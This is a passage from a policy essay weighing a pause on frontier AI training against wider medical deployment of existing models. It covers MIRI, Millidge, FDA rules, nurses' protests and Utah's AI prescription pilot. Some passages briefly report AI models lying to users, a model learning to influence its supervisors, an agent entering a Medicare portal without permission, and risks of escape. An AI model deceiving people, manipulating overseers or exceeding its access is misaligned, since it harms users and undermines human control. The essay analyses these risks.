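A delay may also be harder to end than its supporters suppose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how arms control and environmental treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty, though most explained how a dissatisfied state could leave before the goal was reached. Under an AI treaty, companies would work hard to satisfy any condition for lifting the limits on paper, and other people might fight to keep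 the limits after the danger had passed. Finke recommends setting the limits for a fixed period and founding a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing them.

The length of the delay matters. Laboratories could easily have resumed training after the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed. Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that might last decades. A later government could lift that halt too, but by then many people whom new medicines might have saved would have died.

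### A pause on self-improvement alone

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a pause in September 2026 that is much narrower than a general slowdown in frontier training. He thinks AI is deeply dangerous only when applied to recursive self-improvement and the fields that contribute to it, such as AI research, hardware design and AI-related coding. He would also stop companies from training models on long tasks that teach the general strategic skills an AI would need to take over. Companies could keep training new models for biology, mathematics and chemistry.

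Millidge starts from the fact that AI abilities are uneven. A model is good at whatever its developer collected data for and trained it to do, and money and labour spent on one subject can't go to another. The leading companies now devote vast resources to coding and automated AI research. If the law banned that work, Millidge expects them to move some of those resources to biology and materials science, so a pause might speed up medicine in the short run. He guesses that a developer who spent a frontier model's entire computing and data budget on biology research could make it 10 to 100 times more capable in that field, but he doesn't say how he would measure this.

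Millidge also thinks companies would resist his pause less than a complete halt, because they could still make a lot of money. He concedes that the pause would be much harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to know what went into each large training run. He also accepts that, in the long run, science would progress more slowly than it could with self-improving AI.

The argument is weakest in linking spare computing power to better medicine. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, agrees with him that the money is going to the wrong place. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she compares the $540 billion or more that companies planned to spend on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. The first figure is at least 75 times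 the second, but the institute is only one funder of cancer research, and some of that infrastructure also runs existing models.

But Javorsky thinks cancer research is short of data and trials, and already has more scientists than it can equip. More than 90% of the treatments that work against cancer in mice fail in people, and a cancer trial may have to follow patients for five or six years. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because scientists had spent decades filling a database with known structures. Cancer researchers have no comparable database. Trey Ideker, a precision-oncology researcher, expects AI and big data to make major progress against cancer within eight years, but does not think AI alone will solve it (Fortune, 2025). If they are right, Millidge's biology model would help most where good data already exist, and a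 government that wanted faster cures would also have to pay to collect the missing data.

Millidge is too relaxed about biological weapons. He admits that people could use a biology model to design dangerous viruses, but he regards this as a general danger of technology that existing laws and institutions can probably handle. He compares it to Google search. Yet Anthropic decided how to release Fable 5.1 partly because it judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. A model 10 times better at biology might well replace them. The narrow pause would reduce the risk that AI escapes human control, but it could increase the risk that someone uses AI to start a pandemic.

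### How soon medicine makes an AI dangerous

MIRI considered a similar idea a year earlier and was far more pessimistic. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) discusses a hypothetical international centre that would be the only place in the world allowed to do frontier AI research and would have to halt at the first warning sign. MIRI would prefer to shut such a centre down, but it considers how the centre could produce the most medicine at the least risk if someone insisted on running it.

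The answer depends on which subjects make an AI dangerous soonest. MIRI guesses that these are computer programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory and decision theory, and that medicine and physics come later. A model trained on programming and machine learning starts with skills it can use to improve itself, and one trained on psychology learns how to influence the people supervising it. Developers train current chatbots on all of these subjects together.

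MIRI thinks training a model on medical papers alone would not be enough, because the papers mention the outside world and reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. The centre would therefore have a weak AI first translate the medical facts in the papers into a special-purpose language. The centre would then train a new model only on those facts, and stop at the first warning sign of the kinds that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, already showed. MIRI thinks such a project might conceivably produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before it had to stop.

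MIRI and Millidge disagree about how capable a specialized AI can become without becoming general. Millidge says that skill in one field transfers poorly to others, so a biology model is very unlikely to learn to improve AI. MIRI argues that an AI cannot keep getting better at medicine without getting generally smarter, because medical facts reflect a larger world that it will begin to infer. Both could be right over different ranges, since MIRI accepts that there is some room for progress before the danger begins, and Millidge expects the safe range to cover the next few factors of ten. Neither gives developers a test for finding where that range ends.

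People who want to combine a frontier slowdown with medical AI can use MIRI's ranking, but they cannot claim MIRI's support. MIRI thinks the sensible policy is to stop, and it calls even this careful project extremely dangerous. It says it would trust only a handful of people to run such a project, and that governments shouldn't take its word for who those people are.

### The claim that hospitals underuse existing models

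The case for wider use comes mostly from doctors and hospital managers, who seldom discuss frontier training. The boldest claim is from Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group. In The Fulcrum's *AI Could Save Thousands—So Why Is Healthcare Still Hitting the Brakes?*, he complains that doctors treat generative AI as a tool for billing and paperwork. He believes that using it to improve care could help prevent hundreds of thousands of American deaths a year, but he shows no calculation for that number.

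Pearl's examples are more persuasive. A patient with high blood pressure sees a doctor for about 18 minutes every three or four months. A model connected to a home blood pressure cuff could track the readings between visits and alert the doctor if they were getting worse. A much simpler program could do part of this, which supports the view that better models aren't what is missing. He also wants AI to advise people who fall ill at night and must decide whether to go to an emergency department.

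City Journal reports that the physician Eric Topol has stressed a more modest benefit, that AI could relieve doctors of digital paperwork and let them pay more attention to patients. Existing models can draft notes, so this gain would depend very little on the next training run.

*AI Chief* (Kayser, 2026) reports that most American health systems began seriously considering the use of advanced AI across whole organisations only in late 2022. Philip Payne, who is in charge of AI at BJC HealthCare in St Louis, told a Newsweek conference that the field has decades of research behind it but has only now become able to deploy AI at scale. Aguirre likewise writes of AI in general that people have explored only a little of what current systems can do.

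All this supports the view that existing models have unused potential, but does not show how much. Much of the delay comes from the practical work of adoption, which hospitals would have to do whether or not companies paused training. Pearl's forecast also relies partly on new models. He assumes that language models will keep doubling in power and so become 8 to 16 times more clinically capable in three years. He expects some of the improvement to come from training existing models on patient conversations and medical records. This is also development, so a strict pause might forbid it.

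### Newton's challenge

In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) argues that the technology executives who called for a slowdown and the president who dismissed their warnings both failed to ask what happens to patients in the meantime. He cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and describes studies of sepsis alerts and breast screening in which AI seemed to help. He argues that a slowdown would accept harms that people can count today in order to avoid harms that might never happen.

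Newton has a commercial interest in the answer. He is chief executive of xCures, which sells AI-powered clinical decision support, according to his biography in Medical Economics, which published the article. He tells readers that he runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories from everywhere they have received care. A broad restriction on medical AI might cost that company a lot of money. He may still be right about sepsis, but his commercial interest is a reason to check whom he is arguing against.

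Newton is mostly arguing against a policy that nobody in the pacing debate had proposed. He warns that hospitals would have to shelve stroke detectors, and points out that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, none of which resembles the runaway intelligence in the headlines. Neither Amodei's plan nor the 2023 letter would affect those devices. Newton partly recognises this, because he challenges anyone who wants to slow only the frontier to make that clear and to draft an exemption for medicine.

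That is a fair demand, since lawmakers can easily write "AI" when they mean something narrower. But Newton's best anecdote also supports the case for slowing frontier training. He says that every day he sees information a doctor needs stuck in another hospital's record system. An agreement between the two hospitals might give the doctor access to it, which a new frontier model would not do.

### What a medical carve-out would have to say

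Scher and colleagues proposed something like a carve-out a year before Newton asked for one. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². A technical body could exempt activities that its director judged safe, and the treaty gives medical technology as an example. An exemption could even allow a supervised run above the 10²⁴ limit. But the treaty does not define medical technology, and the United States or China could veto any exemption, so a maker of stroke detectors would want a firmer guarantee.

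An automatic exemption for narrow medical AI is the easiest part to write. It should depend on what the software can do, because a company could describe almost any chatbot as medical. A program might qualify if it performs a stated clinical task, cannot write software or hold a general conversation, and used less than 10²² operations in training. By the approximation given earlier, that is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, far more than a program that reads scans would need. Medical regulators would still check whether the program works.

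Because some clinics rely on general-purpose models, a rule pausing frontier training should state that existing models may stay in service and that developers may repair them, including by correcting medical errors and closing security holes. It might also require developers to give clinics long notice before retiring a model, since clinics could not expect a better replacement during a pause.

Fine-tuning on medical records is a harder case. The draft treaty would count any further training of an existing model as post-training, and ban it above 10²³ operations. For a model with a trillion parameters, that limit allows about 17 billion tokens, or 33 million clinical notes of 500 tokens each. Approval would be required starting at about 3.3 million notes, which a large hospital group could plausibly reach. A sensible exemption would allow such work if the developer retested the model afterwards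 and showed that it had not become better at AI research or cyberattacks. The exemption would also need a deadline for the regulator's answer, because a hospital cannot plan around an open-ended review.

Drug-design models should not be automatically exempt from a training slowdown. A model that designs useful proteins may also help to design toxins, even if its developer describes it as medical in good faith. Millidge would let companies train such a model but MIRI would not, and a government would have to decide, probably case by case.

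Finally, hospitals need chips to run all this. The draft treaty would allow clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities. A clinic that buys AI through a cloud service would notice no difference, but a research hospital with its own machines might have to admit inspectors. The carve-out should define what inspectors may look at, since patients' records would be on the same computers.

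### Would a training slowdown put hospitals off?

Even a perfect exemption for existing models might not protect their adoption in medicine. Hospital boards that hear governments call AI too dangerous to develop may decide not to buy any of it, and few will read the definitions of which models are exempt. Insurers may be nervous for the same reason.

Buyers also pay for improvements they expect later. At the conference Kayser reported on, Rohit Chandra, the chief digital officer of Cleveland Clinic, said that today's technology is "probably the most immature version that we're going to see". He described adopting AI as setting out on a journey rather than buying a finished product. A hospital that thinks this way has less reason to adopt AI if the improvements are about to stop. Companies that build clinical products on frontier models might also find it harder to raise money.

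Slowing frontier training would also let hospitals test a model they could expect to keep, and let clinicians learn how it tends to behave. The ten weeks or so between GPT-6 Astra and its successor are less than most hospitals need to run a proper trial, so by the time doctors have evidence about one model, its developer is selling another.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is too recent to provide evidence. A pause would probably discourage hospitals only slightly from buying mammography software, which they buy for what it does now. It would probably discourage them more from buying general assistants, which many hospitals buy partly for what they may become. The objection would be a good one if a government announced a pause in training alone, but the government could reduce the harm by funding hospital trials of existing models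 at the same time.

### Relying on systems nobody fully understands

Some critics of AI will object that using existing models more widely concedes too much. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of modern models as effectively opaque. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and models still lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. It seems inconsistent to argue that such systems are too poorly understood to improve but safe enough to use in a hospital.

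One reply is that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. Surgeons used general anaesthesia for generations before anyone had a good explanation of how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. An opaque model that only reads mammograms can make a limited set of mistakes, and researchers can count them in a trial. Opacity is far more dangerous in a model that could act on its own and resist correction. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow continued use of current applications they consider safe, but ban the large training runs that might produce a more dangerous model.

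The reply works well for narrow medical AI but less well for a chatbot, because patients may ask a chatbot anything and no trial can cover every question. People do sometimes correct the errors. Newton has watched hospitals scale back or rebuild AI systems that produced "noise instead of insight", and thinks they were right. But wider use weakens the claim that people can correct existing models, because a hospital that has dismissed half of its transcribers cannot easily switch off the program that replaced them.

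The term "existing models" also covers more powerful systems each year. Every leading model that a hospital can buy in December 2026 is more powerful than GPT-4, so proposing wide use of existing models now means recommending systems that the 2023 letter was meant to prevent. In 2025, Aguirre thought that systems comparable to the best then available were "probably manageable", provided governments strictly limited which powerful models developers could release for anyone to modify. Today's models are considerably more capable than those.

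## The case for restraining deployment as well

Slowing training while spreading existing models makes sense only if those models are fit for wide use. Many doctors, nurses and campaigners doubt that they are, at least in medicine. They argue that AI already in use harms people, and that hospitals and companies are deploying it before anyone has gathered the evidence or written the rules. Some also worry that governments will find AI much harder to restrain once people depend on it, which could happen even with a faultless model.

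A critic of deployment may want to forbid the use of a tool until something changes, or to allow it under certain conditions. For a hospital tool, these might include a trial beforehand, monitoring afterwards, a clinician's right to override the output, or a rule about who pays for mistakes. Most critics want conditions, although a condition that no product can meet is a halt in practice.

### Physicians for AI Safety

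Three doctors from Britain, the United States and Germany founded Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. They ask physicians and medical students everywhere to sign a one-sentence statement that the world should make preventing severe harm from AI "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war".

Richard Armitage, a British GP, and the other two founders set out their position in the essay *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026). They oppose deploying advanced systems "that lack proven safeguards against harm", though they are not against all forms of AI. They also want independent evaluation, openness about safety incidents, and national and international rules. The essay opens with the case of an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal without permission. The present harms they list include mistaken clinical recommendations, health misinformation, biased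 algorithms, breaches of confidentiality and unhealthy emotional reliance on chatbots. In future, they fear engineered pandemics and loss of human control.

The founders don't define "advanced" or "proven". A program that reads mammograms is probably not advanced in their sense, while ChatGPT presumably is. If "proven" means what it does for a new drug, hardly any general-purpose model qualifies, and their position would take chatbots off the market. If it means that outsiders have tested the model for dangerous abilities, GPT-6 Astra might already pass. The vagueness is partly deliberate. Armitage explains that the statement is short so that doctors can sign it without endorsing any forecast or policy. A long list of signatures would therefore be good evidence that doctors are worried, but not that they want a halt.

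The founders' model is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which American and Soviet doctors started in 1980. Its members argued that doctors could only prevent nuclear war, because it would leave no patients to treat. Ira Helfand, a former president of the organisation, has signed the new statement, according to a letter from Armitage reproduced in *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026). The comparison with nuclear war suits engineered pandemics better than wrong diagnoses, because AI may also help patients, whereas nuclear weapons never did.

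Deaton also presents the sentence as a joint statement with six large medical bodies, but they were making a different complaint, one a doctor could agree with while having no opinion on frontier AI. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, had praised AI's second opinions as "much better informed than any doctor in the country". According to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026), the American Medical Association and five specialty societies replied that such talk diminishes physicians' expertise.

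### Harm from AI already in use

The argument from present harm doesn't depend on any forecast. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) complain that the world is debating extinction while a real threat to public health goes unaddressed. They cite a study in which even the best chatbot gave potentially very harmful medical advice almost one time in ten.

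Nurses have been protesting for longer, and mostly about older software. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, with more than 225,000 members, complains most about prediction programs in electronic health records. Some of these programs sound an alarm when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others estimate how ill a patient is, and managers use this "acuity score" to decide how many nurses a ward needs. The union's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* argues that the alarms are excessive and sometimes wrong, and that the software often misses patients whom a nurse at the bedside would have caught.

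Even a fairly good alarm will often be wrong if the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are developing sepsis, and the software catches 16 of them but also sounds for 10% of the other 980. Nurses then answer 114 alarms, of which 98 are false, and four patients with sepsis get no alarm. A manager may see software that catches 80% of cases, while nurses see alarms that are wrong about six times out of seven. Nurses also notice the cases it misses. Hwang (2024), in the union's magazine, quotes a nurse on one sepsis warning system: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off."

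A false alarm wastes time and may also lead to the wrong treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert that nearly led staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient before a clinician stepped in. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis, but a patient whose kidneys have failed may be unable to clear them.

That patient was lucky that someone could say no. At UC Davis Medical Center in California, nurses could not question the sepsis model's results without a doctor's approval, according to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024), which cites the Wall Street Journal. National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. In hospitals with software that predicts patients' outcomes or complications, 40% of nurses said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement. Half of all respondents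 worked for employers that used automated acuity scores, and 69% of those nurses said the scores did not match their own assessments. About 12% received computer-generated reports when another nurse handed over a patient. One union official had seen such reports leave out that a patient had Covid-19.

The union was already campaigning against AI when it polled its members, and the angriest nurses may have been the most likely to respond. A disagreement between a nurse's assessment and the software's also doesn't show which was right. But nurses know whether they can change a score, so the finding about overrides is the survey's most convincing.

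Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses a program called Advance Alert Monitor at 21 hospitals to warn nurses of patients whose health may soon decline. KQED reported that the company estimates the program saves about 500 lives a year, but nurses complain that its alarms are inaccurate. Both could be right, as in the example above, where most alarms are false but the software still finds 16 people in danger. If Kaiser's estimate is correct, switching the program off for six months would lead to about 250 more deaths. Letting nurses overrule it would lead to far fewer, unless they often overruled it wrongly.

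In its petition *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, the American digital rights group Fight for the Future raises harms that have little to do with error. It warns that AI could help the authorities track immigrants, people seeking abortions and people receiving gender-affirming care. A more accurate model would make this worse. The group also fears that software trained on biased records will repeat the bias, and it objects to machines deciding who gets care, though it accepts that AI may have some uses in medicine. A pause in frontier training would address none of these complaints, because they concern software and data that hospitals already have.

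### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The complaint about evidence and rules is broader than the nurses' complaint, because it applies even to tools that may turn out to work well. More than sixty experts convened by the *Journal of the American Medical Association* found that most medical AI tools lack FDA clearance, and that developers of the cleared ones have seldom tested whether they make people healthier (Handler, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*). Robert Califf, a former FDA head, warned that no American health system can validate an algorithm once it is in use. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

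Against this background, the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. A law of 2016 takes such software out of the definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's hands, if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
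- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software that offered a list of options could qualify, but software that gave a single answer or a risk score was a device. On 6 January 2026 the agency kept the view that a single answer fails the criterion, but announced that it would not enforce the law against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other criteria are met. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA can withdraw this leniency at any time. They found it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

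*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives examples of where the line now falls.

| The FDA will not enforce its rules | The FDA still regulates | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting heart trouble in the next 24 hours | The doctor has too little time to check |
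| Recommending one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | The software interprets a signal |
| Drafting a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Producing the findings from the scan | The software interprets an image |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain | Choosing one for back pain after an injury | The patient may need urgent treatment |

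There is a good argument for the change. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Covington, 2026) notes that critics of the 2022 rule thought it forced developers to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. Adding bad options to a doctor's list does not improve safety. But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the same law firm, observes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. In practice, the developer, which has an interest in the answer, will make that judgement first.

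Katherine Goodman, an epidemiologist, and Daniel Morgan, a physician, both at the University of Maryland, responded a week later in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). They expect that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take patients' histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. But the exemption does not cover software meant for patients. Alarms for sepsis and stroke are also still regulated devices, so the new guidance does not explain the nurses' complaints, which also predate it.

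Goodman and Morgan are more worried about AI that acts by itself than about older tools, where a doctor in theory checks each output before acting on it. The newer AI leaves only the difficult cases to a doctor, so it has to recognize which cases are difficult, and they think AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at passing medical exams. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They also want studies of how an AI should hand a patient over to a doctor, who may miss a symptom if the AI's summary is too short or too long.

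They call for larger trials that follow real decisions and patients, monitoring after deployment, and access for independent researchers to companies' data, but not for a halt. Trials alone will struggle to keep up with software updates. Handler notes that a developer may update a sepsis algorithm weekly and that a generative model can change daily, so the tested version may have been replaced by the time a trial ends. This strengthens the earlier argument that slower development would give hospitals time to test what they use.

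### Utah's prescription pilot and the problem of dependence

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act. In January 2026 the state agreed to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional had already written. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) explains that in the first phase a doctor reviews every decision before it goes to the pharmacy, and that in the second phase doctors would review them only afterwards.

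The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested in an April letter that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They asked the state to suspend the AI prescription pilot because they feared that patients who no longer saw a doctor might "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). The state refused. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reports that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme and that Doctronic expects to move to fully automated refills soon.

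In July, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations asked the national federation of medical boards to oppose all such systems until someone had reviewed their safety and legality. They feared that continued use could "normalize AI systems performing core medical functions" before safeguards and independent evidence exist. This could happen under Utah's phased approach, because the state only has to relax supervision of a system people are already used to, rather than decide to remove the doctor from a new and untested one.

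Dependence on AI could grow in several ways. Doctors may lose skills that they no longer practise. Hospitals may cut staff to save money. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that a virtual nurse developed with Nvidia costs $9 an hour, against roughly $40 for a registered nurse. Vendors may also add AI to software that hospitals already rely on. Kaiser introduced its electronic records with Epic Systems in 2004, and Epic now says it has "moved quickly" to embed AI throughout its software. A hospital that disliked the new features could not simply drop the system that holds its patients' records.

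AI is already widely used. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they use AI. Many of them could probably stop tomorrow with little trouble, since a physician can use a chatbot to look something up without depending on it.

Dependence on existing models could weaken a later slowdown. Under the coordinated pausing scheme of 2023, a developer whose new model failed a safety test would also have to restrict similar models already in use. If thousands of clinics needed one of those models, the developer and the government would be under great pressure to decide that it was not similar enough to restrict. Each year of wider use makes it less likely that an existing model could be withdrawn if it proved dangerous, yet people who want to spread existing models while pausing frontier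 training tend to assume that it could.

But hospitals also depend on electricity and antibiotics, and nobody thinks they should have refused them. Dependence on an AI tool is a problem only if someone may need to withdraw it, which is much likelier for a frontier model than for software that reads mammograms. Hospitals could also limit their dependence by keeping enough trained staff to work without the AI and rehearsing for failures. That would use up some of the savings from using AI, so a hospital might not do it unless a regulator insisted.

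### What the critics want

The nurses' union made the broadest demand for a halt in medicine. In 2024 its president called for "an immediate pause on implementing A.I. in health care settings", which would stop new tools but might not remove those already in use. Its later demands are mostly for strict conditions rather than a halt. The union's executive director, Bonnie Castillo, wants AI law to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for the greatest caution until something is scientifically proven safe. Few algorithms, if any, meet the union's standard, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*.

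| Critic | What they would halt | Conditions they want |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians for AI Safety (Armitage) | Deployment of advanced systems without proven safeguards | Independent evaluation, openness about incidents |
| Fight for the Future | Unregulated use in healthcare | Protection of health, privacy and rights |
| National Nurses United | New AI in care (2024), new data centres in North Carolina (2026) | Testing before use, monitoring, right to override, patients' consent |
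| Utah Medical Licensing Board | Utah's prescription pilot | – |
| Public Citizen and ten other groups | AI prescription renewals, pending review | An accountable clinician, disclosure to patients, preserved records |
| Goodman and Morgan | – | Trials, monitoring, access to companies' data |

The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also wrote to the Utah board about the pilot and urged it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

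Only some of these critics also want to restrain development. Public Citizen does, since it joined the November lawsuit to block work on the most advanced models. The moratorium on data centres that National Nurses United (2026) proposed to North Carolina's leaders would also slow development if other states copied it. But data centres can be used to train models or to run those used in patient care, so a moratorium is an imprecise way to restrain either development or deployment.

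### What waiting costs patients, and who takes the risk

One reply is that delay also harms patients. The fair comparison is with current care, in which doctors make mistakes and many people cannot see one. Utah officials argue that AI prescription renewals save money and time, especially in rural areas with few physicians. For someone there whose prescription runs out, the alternative to an AI renewal may be no renewal. Goodman and Morgan accept much of this. They call access to American healthcare "abysmal" and are cautiously enthusiastic about how the new tools might improve it.

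An invented example shows when testing first is worth the delay. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of working, in which case it saves 100 lives a year, and a 20% chance of failing, in which case it costs 50. Hospitals can use it at once without testing, spend a year on a trial and then use it only if it works, or use it at once and monitor it closely enough to spot a failure after a year. Ignoring any lives saved or lost during the trial itself, the expected results over ten years are:

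- untested use: 10 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50) = 700 lives saved
- trial first: 9 × 0.8 × 100 = 720 lives saved
- immediate use with monitoring: 10 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 790 lives saved.

On these figures, a trial beats untested use only if the tool would stay in service for more than eight years. Monitoring beats both, which favours placing conditions on deployment over halting it. But monitoring works only if hospitals can detect a failure and then stop using the tool. Califf doubts that they can detect failures, and the argument about dependence casts doubt on whether they could stop. If monitoring fails, the result falls back to 700, and the trial looks better.

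Utah's pilot is a good place to apply this. Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that initial results suggested the programme was working. Those results come from the phase in which a doctor checks every renewal first, so they can't show how safe the AI would be without that check. The state could extend this phase and count how often doctors reject the AI's decisions before moving to the second. Patients would lose little, since they would still get their renewals.

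The nurses want AI compared with a properly staffed ward rather than with care as it is, because research has shown that safe staffing saves lives. They say that hospitals created the staff shortage AI is supposed to relieve, and that 1.3 million licensed nurses are choosing not to work. They are right that a hospital should consider hiring nurses before it buys software. But stopping the software would not by itself add any nurses, and patients who are ill now would still depend on current staffing.

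Their answer about risk is stronger, because an average can improve while the gains and losses fall on different people. The hospital and the developer gain financially, but a patient suffers the error, and a nurse may lose a licence over a decision the software made. Public Citizen and its allies cite research suggesting that some vendors write broad protections for themselves into their contracts, while patients struggle to get the records that would show what went wrong. Liability rules could make the companies pay for some of that harm and give them a reason to build more cautious AI. The American Medical Association called for clear accountability in August, in *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*.

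Patients have mostly not been asked whether they accept the risk. In a January 2026 survey of 1,007 American adults, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, according to *Physicians' evolving relationship with AI in 5 notes* from Becker's Physician Leadership. The nurses' union wants hospitals to use AI in diagnosis and treatment only on patients who have opted in. In Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to “Do No Harm” in Biomedicine* (2023), the ethics fellow Carole Federico suggested a weaker rule, that patients should be told and could opt out. Both rules would work for a program that renews one person's prescription, but not for an acuity score that sets the number of nurses on a ward, because a patient who refused to be scored would still share those nurses with everyone else.

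## The case for controlling release and leaving training free

Many of the critics in the last section want evidence before a hospital uses a tool. Some people would apply the same principle to frontier models. Under this kind of rule, called a release gate, companies could train whatever they liked but could release a model to the public only after it had passed a safety test.

One reason to regulate release rather than training is that regulators can test a finished model instead of guessing about a planned one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei describes the problems guessing caused in Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. When the company set requirements for future models in advance, items that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were left out.

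Outsiders also usually need access to a model before it can harm them or help them harm others. A terrorist who wants advice on growing a virus, for example, can't question an unreleased model without stealing its weights or recruiting one of the developer's employees. The exception is a model that escapes on its own.

Product law also mostly controls release rather than development. A carmaker may build any prototype but needs approval to sell it. However, aircraft makers need permission for test flights, and drug companies need it for trials in people, because both can hurt somebody long before the product is on sale. Applied strictly to AI, the same principle would cover a developer that lets an unreleased model act on the internet.

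The last reason is that developers and everyone else can learn what goes wrong during a gradual release. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it. A limited preview with a million conversations would produce about ten dangerous answers, and the developer could fix the fault before 100 million conversations produced about a thousand of them.

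OpenAI made this argument when it released GPT-5.6 to a few partners in June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) automatically searching for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI still conceded that no evaluation can represent every product, attack or real workflow. It wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they hindered honest users.

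A preview release works well for catching faults that are fairly common and not too serious. If a chatbot confuses two drug names, it will do so during the preview, and someone may notice. A preview doesn't work for a harm so large that the first case is a disaster.

### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei's June essay, written three months before he called for slower progress, contains the fullest proposal for a release gate. Until then he had supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them. The remarkable ability of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find software flaws persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He now wanted to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with release "blocked or reversed" if a model fell short of high safety standards.

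Under his plan, every model above a compute threshold would undergo tests by a qualified third party for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of the AI
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three.

The testers could be a government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release only on those four grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their weights and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. The compute threshold would determine only which models needed testing, so a company could train a model of any size it could afford.

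This gate would give a hospital little protection. A chatbot that gave bad advice about chest pain would pass, since medical error is not one of the four grounds, and the gate would not address the nurses' complaints about sepsis alarms. But the hospital could lose a product if the government recalled the underlying model.

Amodei wants drug regulators to move faster. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and he wants agencies to prepare now to accept AI simulation in place of some animal tests and some stages of human trials. For uses of AI, as opposed to AI models, he worries more about slow regulators than about missed dangers. It is coherent to treat uses and models differently, although much of the urgency comes from the drugs he expects future models to design.

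He also admitted that controls on release might not be enough for long. If AI systems came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, he wrote, governments might need more aggressive measures.

### How the US government held back releases in 2026

Anthropic was the first to hold back a powerful model in 2026. In April it shared Mythos only with selected partners, according to The Information. The government became involved in June.

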